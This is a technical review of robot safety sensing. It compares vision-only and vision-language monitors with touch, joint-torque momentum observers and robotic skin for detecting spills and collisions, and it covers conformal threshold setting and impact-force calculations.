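The touch reading is of little use for judging whether the present state is safe, but it helps a good deal in predicting the next second of pouring. It scored only 0.221 on the present label, on a scale where 1 means that the reading settles whether the state is safe. That label depends on whether rice is spilling now, whereas the bottle's weight matters only for a later tilt. This is the prediction gap in a real robot, and an engineer who chose sensors by their score on the present label would have left out touch despite its value for prediction.

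### Setting the thresholds

A spill classifier gives a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the robot stops. A threshold of 0.5 would miss some spills here because the colour model gave them almost no chance of happening. Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from examples that were not used to train the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the method works with any model, however poor, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases.

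For the rice, the procedure starts with 50 recorded spills. For each one, the model forecasts the movement that caused the spill, and the highest predicted probability becomes that spill's score. Kim and colleagues chose to accept at most 12% of spill-causing movements. With *n* calibration spills and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ = ⌊51 × 0.12⌋ = 6

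Among the scores each model gave just before the 50 spills, the sixth-lowest was 0.02 for the colour model and 0.24 for the model with touch. The colour model therefore put the chance of a spill at about 2% or less before at least 6 of the spills, while the model with touch put it below 24% before only five.

Both filters have the same target miss rate of 12%, but the colour filter needs a much lower threshold, 0.02, to reach it, so it also stops every harmless pour that scores above 0.02. This threshold doesn't mean that the robot accepts a 2% risk.

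| Filter | Threshold | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

With the colour filter, the robot poured from full and empty bottles at almost the same rate, as expected if the filter could not tell them apart. Calibration had made the filter block more pours but had not helped it distinguish the bottles. Adding touch sensing left the spill rate unchanged and more than tripled the share of harmless pours that went ahead, though the filter still blocked 40% of them.

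Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a spill is. If half of the bottles are full and refusing to pour from an empty one carries a penalty of 1, a robot that never pours incurs a penalty of 1 for every empty bottle. The filter with touch incurs an average of 0.40 per empty bottle and 0.14 times the spill penalty per full one, so it beats never pouring only if the spill penalty is less than about 4.3. For the colour filter, the limit is about 1.3. With the earlier example's penalty of 10 per spill, both filters would do worse than never pouring. A lower tolerated miss rate might change this for the filter with touch, but the trials covered only one setting.

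The observed miss rate of 14% is slightly above the 12% target, but this is no reason to suspect the method. The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so the miss rate for any one set can be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true rate for a given number of calibration cases. With 50 spills, the true miss rate would lie between roughly 5% and 20% for nine calibration sets out of ten. They suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which here would require about 1,000 spills.

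The guarantee has two further limits. It covers only one proposed movement, but a robot that holds still after a refusal will propose another half a second later, giving the filter several chances to accept a bad one. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of spill. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a filter for a simulated ball in a maze that accepted 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, close to its 2% target, but 15.3% of those made dangerous by a block in the ball's path. In the rice task, the misses could similarly be concentrated among the lighter loads.

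### How much this supports internal sensing

The wax result is evidence about thermal cameras, which are not internal sensors, and it does not suggest that joint torque or fingertip pressure sensing could have replaced one. The experiment shows that a vision-only filter can fail badly when the images leave out the quantity that matters, but this is only the first premise of the argument for internal sensors.

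Even as evidence about thermal cameras, the result is partly circular. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as safe or unsafe from the thermal image, so a model given that image only had to learn a brightness threshold, and near-perfect classification was close to guaranteed. A thermometer in the wax would have given labels that did not depend on either camera, and might have exposed errors in the thermal reading. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pick out hot and cold water bottles that look identical in colour. In *Safe-Night VLA*, they treat their thermal images as relative colours, not calibrated temperatures, and point out that the signal disappears if an object and its background emit the same amount of heat radiation. The circularity undermines the lift rates less, because the pan has to physically leave the hot plate, however the wax was labelled.

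The colour baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Wax changes its appearance as it melts, so the images hold some evidence of heat, and the encoder may have discarded part of it. Mootz and colleagues found this problem in their maze, where the block was plainly visible in the images but the world model's encoder did not keep it. When they used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, with no added sensor, the system refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the original encoder at the same target miss rate. Kim and colleagues tried neither such an encoder nor a timer for how long the pan had been on the plate.

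These objections are weaker for the rice experiment, because images of a closed, opaque bottle contain no information about its contents, so a better encoder would not help. More cautious planning would not help much either. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) plan for the worst outcome that is plausible under their world model, to handle hidden factors such as the mass of a fried egg or the oil on a spatula. On a real robot arm, this cut a safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13% without another sensor. The method works when some action is safe whatever the hidden factor is. But the worst plausible case for an opaque bottle is always that it is full, so a cautious planner would never pour.

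The rice experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that contact sensing can provide information that a model needs for prediction and can't get from images. It doesn't show that a tactile fingertip is the right sensor to buy. Joint torque also reflects the weight of a bottle, and many arms already measure it, but neither model received it. A trial with torque in place of touch would have shown whether the robot needed new hardware or whether its existing readings were enough.

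Kim and colleagues also chose both tasks because a camera cannot see the key variable, and they acknowledge that they ran experiments only in settings where they could control how much the robot observes. That was a sensible way to find out how such a filter fails. But the gap between 18% and 60% applies to bottles that are opaque by design, and it does not measure how often a household or factory robot meets a hazard of this kind. For a clear plastic bottle, the gap might be close to zero.

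## How well vision-only monitors recognise and foresee danger

Kim and colleagues chose bottles whose contents no camera could see. Most hazards around a robot are at least partly visible, but a vision-only monitor can still miss them. Sometimes the images lack the evidence, and the robot needs another sensor or a better-placed camera. When the model misreads evidence that is in the images, a better vision model may be enough.

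When a model gets an answer wrong, comparing it with people is a rough way to tell whether the images contained the evidence it needed. If people reliably get the right answer from the same images, the evidence was there. If they also fail, it was probably missing, although people are also bad at some visual judgements, such as estimating distances.

### A benchmark of collisions

TouchSafeBench, the set of simulated robot-and-person episodes from Wang and colleagues, includes such a comparison. In these episodes, a four-legged Spot robot with an arm moves through furnished rooms alongside a person. Wang and colleagues drew 450 clips from the 2,940 episodes for each of two tasks, with 150 clips per class. Each clip shows three moments from one or more cameras.

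- In the present-state task, the model decides whether the robot is operating safely, touching the scene (a wall or furniture) or touching the person.
- In the early-warning task, it decides whether contact with the scene or the person is about to happen. The frames come from the last second before a scene contact, or from 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact with a person.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, as they stood in about May 2026. The nine visual inputs were colour images, four kinds of depth image, and colour combined with each kind of depth. The basic setup had one camera on the robot's arm and one on the person's head, and a fuller setup added two external cameras. One human expert labelled the same clips from colour images.

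| Colour images, two body-mounted cameras / all four cameras | Present state, macro-F1 | Early warning, macro-F1 | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 / 56.2 | 41.1 / 47.5 | 77% / 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 / 51.2 | 48.0 / 48.9 | 64% / 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 / 46.3 | 42.3 / 40.8 | 34% / 34% |
| Human expert | 58.3 / 74.1 | 59.9 / 75.3 | 47% / 22% |

Random guessing would score about 33. The best model score for the present state was 56.2, from GPT-5.5 with all four cameras. The best for early warning was 51.2, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth images from the two body-mounted cameras. Each model score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The expert's lead with four cameras is far larger than this uncertainty.

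Poor prompting does not seem to explain the low scores. Wang and colleagues reworded the prompt, shuffled the answer letters and asked for an answer without supporting estimates. On 120 clips per task, the best of these changes raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Contact with walls and furniture

The models did worst on contact between the robot and the scene. Averaged over models and inputs, they recognised 21.5% of these contacts as they happened, compared with 39% of contacts with the person. The test was slightly unfair, because 22 of the 150 scene-contact clips also showed the robot touching the person, but "touching the person" counted as an error. Leaving those clips out would raise the average to 25% at most, still below the 33% expected from guessing.

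The expert's scores help to explain why. The F1 scores below are for recognising scene contact in the present-state task.

| | Two body-mounted cameras | All four cameras |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 39.8 | 39.5 |
| Human expert | 34.2 | 60.2 |

With only the body-mounted cameras, the expert did no better than the models. Wang and colleagues say this is because no camera covered the robot's whole body and a light contact leaves no visible trace. The outside cameras solved much of the coverage problem, and the expert's score rose by 26 points. The models received the same extra images but gained at most 8 points, so with four cameras much of their trouble was misreading the images rather than missing evidence.

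The comparison uses only one expert, who always did the two-camera clips before the four-camera ones and may have improved with practice. But practice should have helped with every kind of clip, and the expert's score for contact with the person rose by only about 10 points. Even with four cameras, the expert scored 60 on scene contact, compared with 88 on contact with the person. Some of this difference probably comes from light contact, which no ordinary camera would confirm.

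The models' written explanations show clear misreadings. In one clip, a wall filled the arm camera's view during a collision, but the model dismissed it because the robot's body was behind the gripper. In others, the model described a wall or doorway as extremely close but answered "safe" because no overlap or deformation was visible, even though a rigid robot touching a rigid wall produces neither.

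The models had no internal sensor readings. The prompt gave the robot's size and the approximate position of its arm camera, and the models had to infer everything else from the images. TouchSafeBench therefore shows a weakness in vision-only monitoring, but it does not show that proprioception would fix it. Proprioception plausibly would help detect firm contact with a wall, because the motors then meet resistance. It would help less with early warning, because the robot has not touched anything yet. Joint angles might still help with early warning by showing where the arm and its camera are relative to the body, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

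### Alarms that carry little information

The models correctly identified imminent scene contact in 34% of cases. In about half of the remaining cases, they warned about the person instead. A robot that stops at any alarm would have stopped for either warning, so it would have stopped in roughly two in three cases of imminent scene contact.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also raised an alarm on 64% to 77% of near misses, where the robot and the person came close but did not touch. If a monitor warns about as often when no contact is coming as when it is, its warnings are nearly useless for deciding when to stop the robot.

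Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 raised far fewer false alarms but had no better macro-F1. With colour-coded depth images, it gave false alarms on only 14% of near misses, while its F1 for imminent scene contact fell from 37 to 25. Robotics training seems to have made it less likely to raise false alarms without making it much better at detecting collisions. The near-miss rates come from only 50 clips, and Wang and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences under about 20 points.

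Wang and colleagues reduced false alarms more reliably by giving the models an overhead map marked with the paths of the robot and the person. False alarms fell to 34% for GPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for the robotics model. But the models became much worse at recognising the present state, with GPT-5.5 dropping to a macro-F1 of 37, because the map marks only the centre of each body and does not show whether their surfaces touch. A working robot would have to know its own position and track the person to draw such a map, so it could not get this improvement just by giving the model raw images.

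### Why depth images did not help

Depth images did little to help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they give the distance from the camera to every visible surface, which seems useful for monitoring collisions. GPT-5.5's present-state macro-F1 was 50.9 with colour images, 38.3 with depth alone and 51.4 with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with colour, depth or both.

The depth image measures distance from the camera, but the distance that matters is from the robot's body to the obstacle. To convert one into the other, a monitor needs the camera's position on the robot and the extent of the body around it. It also needs a threshold for what counts as contact. None of the inputs included this information with the depth values, and the models evidently did not infer it.

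The depth images were also too coarse to show whether a robot was lightly touching something. The benchmark stores depth in 255 steps over 10 metres, or about 4 centimetres per step, so a robot touching a table can look the same as one 3 centimetres away. Some of the depth images came from a network that estimates depth from the colour images. Because these were computed from the colour images, they added no new information, though they could have made the existing information easier to use. In practice, they mostly left scores the same or lowered them.

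Software can handle geometric calculations instead of the model. In *Code-as-Monitor* (2025), a VLM writes code that tracks simple geometric elements in the scene and checks whether they still satisfy the task's constraints. The system had a 28.7% higher success rate than a baseline under severe disturbances. The code can correctly interpret visual evidence that a model would otherwise misread, but it can only track what is visible.

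### The same failures in real recordings

Rendered images might be unfamiliar to a model trained largely on photographs, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with real recordings of people walking around a wheeled robot. Motion capture measured the true distances. Nobody touched the robot, so they asked instead whether the robot was within 1 metre of the person wearing the camera. GPT-5.5 answered questions about 50 clips per task.

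When judging the present state, the monitor was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and raised false alarms on 10 of 12 near misses. It did better at foreseeing an approach, where it was right 66% of the time and raised false alarms on 4 of 12 near misses. The frames for that task were half a second apart instead of a tenth of a second, which made the robot's movement easier to see.

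GPT-5.5 also had to write down its distance estimates, so Wang and colleagues could check whether its errors came from perception or reasoning. In the present-state task, its answer followed from its own estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so the problem was the estimates. Their correlation with the true distances was 0.24, and in 6 of the 20 frames where the robot was more than 2 metres away, GPT-5.5 put it at less than 1 metre. No person judged these clips, so it is unclear how much of this error is misreading and how much arises because distance is ambiguous in a single camera's view.

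GPT-5.5 also falsely predicted a near-collision in 8 of the 13 approach clips in which the robot stayed far away throughout and was often out of the picture. It seems to have treated a robot it could not find as one that was coming closer, though 13 clips are too few to be sure. Such a tendency would also matter when a camera freezes or goes dark.

### Warnings on recorded robot journeys

TouchSafeBench scores short clips, so it doesn't measure how much warning a monitor would give over a whole journey. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) examines this using 25 recordings of robots moving among people and obstacles, 34,912 frames in all. The study tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters) without training them for the task. In each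 run, a model received between 2 and 32 recent images and classified the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the runs, it also received odometry (the robot's measurement of its own motion) and obstacle distances from LiDAR, a laser rangefinder.

Qwen with images alone had the best accuracy, 73.4%, barely above the 71.6% that a monitor would get by always answering "safe". With 32 images, Qwen recognised 92% of safe frames, 31% of potentially unsafe frames and none of the unsafe ones. The highest recall for unsafe frames across all models and settings was 1.06%, or 15 of 1,419 frames. Some of the missed frames may have received the milder label "potentially unsafe", which would still have been a warning.

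The ground-truth labels came from contact bumpers, distances to pedestrians and laser scans, depending on the robot. For one robot, a frame was unsafe when the nearest obstacle in front was less than 0.35 metres away. The LiDAR input overlapped with the measurement used to define this label, so a simple threshold on it could have reproduced many of the labels. Even with this input, the models almost never answered "unsafe". This is somewhat less surprising given that they had not been told the thresholds.

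Farooq and colleagues found that adding odometry and LiDAR to images made a statistically significant difference in 15 of 96 comparisons, of which 8 favoured images alone and 7 favoured the extra readings. They always added odometry together with LiDAR, which measures the surroundings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of internal sensing.

For the timing of warnings, Farooq and colleagues counted a "potentially unsafe" answer as an alarm and compared it with the time the robot needed to stop:

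required time = reaction time + speed / braking deceleration + safety margin

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs half a second for braking alone. A warning was too late if it left less than the required time, and too early if it left more than that time plus a set interval. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and the counts below use the longest interval, 5 seconds.

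| Model and input | In time | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 2 images with odometry and LiDAR | 17 | 51 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with odometry and LiDAR | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With six images, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but a monitor that warned constantly would have done so before all 86. InternVL's accuracy with six images was only 54%, well below that of always answering "safe", so it was probably raising alarms much of the time. Its 18 timely warnings, covering 21% of the events, are a fairer measure of its usefulness to a robot.

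### A monitor that can stop the robot

Recorded journeys cannot show whether a warning would have prevented harm, because the robot does not respond to it. Peña-Narvaez, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive vision-language monitoring for proactive safety in robot task execution*, let a monitor interrupt a simulated robot. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received a single camera image, the current action and a condition such as "path clear". It rated how likely the condition was to fail within the next second, on a five-step scale from "very improbable" to "very likely". If the rating exceeded a chosen level, the robot stopped, carried out a fallback such as backing away, and made a new plan.

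One task was to drive to a piece of furniture while a person walked about. The other was to pick up cubes beside a second, uncooperative arm. The table gives success rates over about 100 trials per method, in the setting where 80% of trials started on a collision course.

| Monitor | Driving | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each action after it ends | 17% | 21% |
| Checks whether a condition is broken now | 76% | 65% |
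| Forecasts the next second | 89% | 72% |

For driving, forecasting was clearly better than the established method of checking the present, with 89% success against 76%. For the cubes, the 7-point difference could be chance. Peña-Narvaez and colleagues also ran their own monitor without forecasting, and success in driving fell to 18%. They take this as proof that prediction matters most, but the 13-point difference is a better estimate of what forecasting contributed, because the stripped-down monitor almost never intervened (0.1 new plans per run), whereas the established method replanned about 26 times per run.

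It is surprising that such a slow forecast worked. In tests on images from the arm task, the first risk rating arrived 1.14 seconds after the query, when the one-second period it covered had already ended. A single image also doesn't show how fast anyone is moving. Extending the forecast from one second to two or three made no difference to success in driving. The monitor was probably reacting to people who were near and facing the robot's path, early enough for the delay not to matter. The simulated people followed scripted routes, and a real person who suddenly turned would leave less time. The same delay would also make a correct TouchSafeBench warning useless, because the final frames precede contact with a person by less than a second.

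As in the recordings, the ground truth came from other sensors. A driving trial counted as a collision when a laser scanner detected something within half a metre in front of the robot, and the arm trials used the simulator's collision checks. Neither task involved light contact. A forward-facing camera can easily see a person half a metre ahead, so it missed little of the evidence in the driving task, which may be why a vision-only monitor did so well.

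Peña-Narvaez and colleagues also tried a much simpler monitor for the driving task. It used the laser to measure how fast the nearest object was approaching and stopped the robot if contact was less than a second away. It succeeded in 18 of 27 trials that started on a collision course and in all 30 safe trials, with no unnecessary interruptions in the safe trials. The camera monitor probably did better on collision courses, since its 89% overall implies at least 86% in those trials, but it also replanned about eight times in each successful run. The two results are only loosely comparable because the laser monitor had a simpler task plan and a different way of recovering. Again, the same sensor was used both to trigger warnings and to define failure.

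### What newer models change

Newer models have overtaken all of those scored above, and distance judgement in particular has improved. *FlowBench* (November 2026) contains spatial questions about real images. On questions about whether objects are within a certain distance, GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 80.6%, compared with 71.3% for people. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are approximate. GPT-5.5's poor distance estimates may therefore not represent current models.

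The result also makes an expert's failure weaker evidence that a clip lacks the necessary information. If models can read distances that people cannot, a newer model might correctly judge a clip that the expert got wrong. This matters more for near misses, where the expert's false alarms may have come from misjudged distances, than for light contact with a hidden part of the robot, which for physical reasons leaves no trace in the images.

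Progress in perception is uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 basic visual abilities but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max in colour perception. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, the eight models tested had all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in every run. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models. In 53% of failures, the model misperceived something visible. In 41%, it failed to infer something the image implied, and in only 5% did it reason incorrectly from correct observations. The most common single mistake was overlooking the decisive visual cue.

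A monitor also has to be right consistently. In *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, a 2025 test of 36 models, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted the danger in 71% of everyday image sequences but missed 45% to 55% of risks when asked repeatedly. Newer models are more consistent. In November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced 544 easy text and image questions that test whether a model answers correctly every time, including when the question changes slightly. Google reported significant progress over the previous six months, but invited people to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

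Even a monitor that misreads only 2% of images would make 72 mistakes an hour if it checked one image every second. The mistakes would probably come in runs, because consecutive images look alike.

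## What joint torque and touch reveal, and how soon

The vision-language models that missed a robot's collisions with walls had no readings from its motors. An arm that hits a wall slows down while its motors are still driving it, or needs more torque to keep moving. Software can detect both without an image. The usual method compares the arm's motion with the motion its motors and gravity should have produced. If the two differ, something else may be pushing on the arm.

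### Detecting a push from the equation of motion

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, survey these methods. For an arm with rigid joints, they all start from the same equation:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + f = u + τ

Here q is the list of joint angles, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. M(q) is the arm's inertia in its current pose. The C term is the sum of the forces that moving joints exert on one another, g(q) is the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity, and f is friction. On the right, u is the motor torque and τ is the torque from outside contact, which is zero when nothing touches the arm.

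Solving directly for the torque τ requires the joint acceleration. Encoders measure angles, so software would have to differentiate their readings twice, which magnifies small errors. At 1,000 readings per second, an error of 0.00001 radians in each reading can produce an acceleration error of up to 40 radians per second squared.

The generalised-momentum observer avoids this by tracking momentum instead:

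1. Define the arm's generalised momentum as p = M(q)q̇. It depends on joint angles and speeds but not on acceleration.
2. Differentiate it, which gives dp/dt = M(q)q̈ + (dM/dt)q̇. Then replace M(q)q̈ using the equation of motion, and dM/dt using the identity dM/dt = C + Cᵀ. The acceleration drops out, leaving dp/dt = u + τ − f + Cᵀq̇ − g.
3. Compute a predicted momentum p̂ that starts at the true value and changes at the rate u − f + Cᵀq̇ − g + r. This is the same expression with the unknown τ replaced by a running estimate r.
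4. Set r = K(p − p̂), where K is a positive gain that the engineer chooses.

If the model of the arm is exact, these steps give

dr/dt = K(τ − r)

The residual r follows the outside torque with a lag of about 1/K seconds. The software adds up torques over time and compares the total with the measured momentum, so it doesn't need the acceleration.

Each joint has its own residual, which responds only to the outside torque at that joint. A push on the fourth link of a seven-jointed arm can turn joints one to four but not the joints beyond, so the last joint with a residual above its threshold shows which link was hit. The method also works when the arm is at rest. A simpler method that monitors the arm's energy fails in that case because a push that causes no movement transfers no energy.

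The observer began as a way to diagnose broken motors. In his lecture slides *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, De Luca simulates a two-jointed arm whose motors cut out for several seconds. The joint angles did not clearly show the fault, but the residuals reproduced the missing torque. Even a camera that tracked the arm perfectly would have recorded only those angles. *Collision Detection and Safe Reaction with the DLR-III Lightweight Manipulator Arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006) applied this kind of monitoring to collisions on an arm from the German Aerospace Center. According to Haddadin and colleagues, KUKA and Franka later built the momentum method into commercial arms.

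### How quickly the alarm comes

In practice r is never exactly zero, so the robot raises an alarm only when r exceeds a threshold. Haddadin and colleagues set theirs at 5% of each joint's maximum torque, or between 1.75 and 9 newton-metres, and had no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace.

If a constant outside torque τ begins suddenly, r reaches a threshold ε after

t = −ln(1 − ε/τ) / K

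Noise and model errors limited Haddadin and colleagues to gains of 25 to 75 per second on the real arm. The table below uses a gain of K = 50 per second, a threshold of 4 newton-metres, and a push half a metre from the joint.

| Push | Torque at the joint | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80 N | 40 Nm | 2 ms |
| 20 N | 10 Nm | 10 ms |
| 10 N | 5 Nm | 32 ms |
| 8 N or less | 4 Nm or less | No alarm |

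A hard blow therefore triggers the alarm within a few milliseconds, a light push takes much longer, and a very light one never triggers it.

Real arms add a further delay because their joints and links flex. When Haddadin and colleagues drove an arm into a crash-test dummy's head at 2 metres per second, the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the contact force began to rise. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) reports a delay of about 14 milliseconds in earlier tests, when an arm hit a human volunteer's chest at 0.7 metres per second.

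Detecting contact from ordinary video has taken much longer. *A Vision-Based Collision Sensing Method for Stable Circular Object Grasping* (2025) describes a soft gripper, fitted with a fisheye camera, that struck a plate at 0.5 metres per second. It detected the contact from colour images alone, 205 milliseconds later on average. The camera took about 20 frames per second, so waiting for the next frame explains at most 50 milliseconds of the delay.

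A faster optical sensor can close much of the gap. *SpikingTac* (2026) describes a touch sensor that records changes in light behind a soft pad and processes them in 1-millisecond windows. It triggered a stop almost as soon as the robot touched something. Ordinary video is therefore at a disadvantage partly because of its frame rate and processing time, and a faster camera might do better where the contact is visible.

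### What the method mistakes for contact

The observer treats every unexplained torque as contact. When Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4-kilogram mass to the end of an arm without accounting for it in the controller, the observer estimated an outside force of 23.5 newtons, the weight of the mass. A robot with a 15-newton alarm would have stopped as if it had hit something.

For the opaque bottle, this error is also useful. If the controller assumes that the bottle is empty, the residual after lifting it gives the weight of the contents. But a person pressing down on the gripper with the same force would produce nearly the same residual. A camera could show whether anyone was touching the gripper, so torque and images together can distinguish the two cases.

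Friction is harder to deal with because many arms have no joint torque sensors. They estimate torque from the motor current, which also reflects torque lost to friction in the gearbox, and that loss changes with speed, load and temperature. A torque sensor mounted after the gearbox avoids most of the problem, and the arms Haddadin and colleagues tested had one in every joint. A failing motor also produces a residual, as it did in De Luca's simulation, though stopping is often a reasonable response to that as well.

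Engineers can set the threshold by running the arm without contact, recording the largest residual and adding a margin. This prevents most false alarms but makes light contacts undetectable. Choosing the gain involves a similar compromise, and *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes how a poorly chosen gain can cause false alarms that stop the robot. Its method adds inertial sensors to detect contact quickly without these false alarms.

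Another remedy is to filter out slow changes in the residual, since model errors usually vary slowly while impacts are sudden. In the 2008 tests this lowered the threshold from 10% to 5% of maximum torque. But the filter also removes the signal of a slowly tightening squeeze, such as an arm pinning someone against a bench. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running an unfiltered observer alongside it to detect such forces.

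In *CoPRE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) pushed stacks of books with two cheap robot arms that had no force sensors, a small ARX arm and the right arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Each arm made 45 pushes. They trained a network on contact-free movement to predict the normal torque at each joint. They withheld the most recent joint readings from the network because it could otherwise treat the effect of a contact as normal.

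| Share of contacts detected | ARX arm | Unitree G1 arm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard physics model | 0% | 42% |
| Earlier learned model | 0% | 16% |
| CoPRE | 74% | 82% |

The two older methods scored zero on the ARX arm because Zhu and colleagues required no false alarms on a varied set of contact-free movements. That meant setting thresholds so high that the methods missed every push, so the zeros don't mean that the arm's motors carried no sign of contact. On the ARX arm, CoPRE reliably detected stacks that took about 3.5 newtons to slide, compared with 5.5 newtons on the G1. On new contact-free runs of the pushing task, the G1 spent 1.4% of the time in false alarm, or about 50 seconds per hour, which would be a nuisance in a robot that stops at every alarm.

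Joint torque sensing misses some contacts whatever the threshold. If a person pushes along the length of a fully straightened arm, the force passes through the joints without turning them, and the arm's structure absorbs it. Forces near the base can also produce little torque. In both cases the residual stays near zero during the contact, which results in a false safe.

### Force-torque sensors and skin

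A force-torque sensor at the wrist measures the load on the hand directly, so friction in the arm's gearboxes doesn't affect the reading. The reading does include the weight of whatever the hand is holding, and the sensor cannot detect a collision at the elbow. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) instead combines a force-torque sensor at the base of a legged robot with joint torque sensors, which removes the need to model friction.

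Skin measures pressure where the contact happens, so it can easily distinguish a contact at the elbow from the weight of a heavy bottle in the gripper. It can also separate several simultaneous contacts, which Haddadin and colleagues say joint sensors cannot do alone. Joint sensors can locate a single contact precisely. When Haddadin and colleagues placed a 1-kilogram mass at six positions on a stationary arm, the observer located it to within 1.2 centimetres. But that calculation assumes that the robot's shape is known and that the contact force has no twist.

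Recent skins cover more of the robot and react faster. *Bimodal iontronic skins powered by edge intelligence* describes a skin that covers a robot arm with more than 768 pressure sensors and 75 temperature sensors. The temperature sensors could detect a hot pan only once the arm was touching it.

City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced a skin with a reflex for harmful contact, which the team described in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?*, the skin normally sends its signals to the robot's central processor, but sends one straight to the motors when the pressure exceeds a set threshold. It responded within milliseconds in tests that ranged from light touch to potentially damaging force. It covers only limited areas so far,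 and extending it to a whole humanoid would require advances in manufacturing, power use and data processing.

EmArm, a robotic arm from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, has small internal cameras that track how its soft outer layer deforms. According to IBTimes UK's *Scientists Develop Robotic Arm That Can Feel Touch, Recognize Tickling*, the layer covers more than 71,000 square millimetres, about a seventh larger than a sheet of A4 paper. The system distinguished stroking, pinching, poking, tickling and hitting with up to 99.8% accuracy. This is useful for safety because a robot can't safely ignore all touch, but is hard to work with if it stops every time.

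The test most relevant to the argument for internal sensing placed an obstacle, such as a person's hand, where EmArm's vision system could not detect it. The arm touched the obstacle, stopped, judged whether it was temporary and planned another route. Contact sensing clearly supplied information that the images lacked. However, a well-placed second camera might also have detected the obstacle, and the arm had to touch the hand to find it, which is acceptable only if the touch is gentle.

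### The first milliseconds of an impact

Suppose a robot arm moves at 0.25 metres per second towards a hand resting on a table, which stops the hand from moving away. The arm's effective mass, the mass that takes part in the impact, is 5 kilograms. The hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the value for hands and fingers in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

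If the hand behaves like a spring and the motors add no further push, all the arm's energy of motion goes into compressing it:

½mv² = ½kx²

The largest compression is therefore x = v√(m/k), or about 2 millimetres. Multiplying by the stiffness gives the peak force:

F = v√(mk) = 0.25 × √(5 × 75,000) ≈ 153 N

The arm reaches this peak after a quarter of the spring's natural oscillation:

t = (π/2)√(m/k) = (π/2)√(5 / 75,000) ≈ 0.013 s

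A camera at 30 frames per second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, so the contact force can peak and start to fall between two consecutive frames. The later frame then arrives too late to help the robot prevent that peak.

A torque sensor is faster but may also be too slow to lower the peak force much. If the arm starts braking 5 milliseconds after contact, the force has already reached 88 newtons. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then lowers the peak from 153 to about 144 newtons, or only 6%. With the 14-millisecond delay from the chest tests, the force would peak before the arm began to brake.

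Experiments also show that a robot's reaction to contact can come too late to reduce the first force peak. In 2008, Haddadin and colleagues drove a robot arm at 0.4 metres per second into a sprung sled that imitated a human arm, and compared four reactions with no reaction. None of the four reduced the first force peak, which passed in under 25 milliseconds. Hard impacts on the head last only 4 to 10 milliseconds. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) likewise reports peaks well above its 15-newton alarm threshold.

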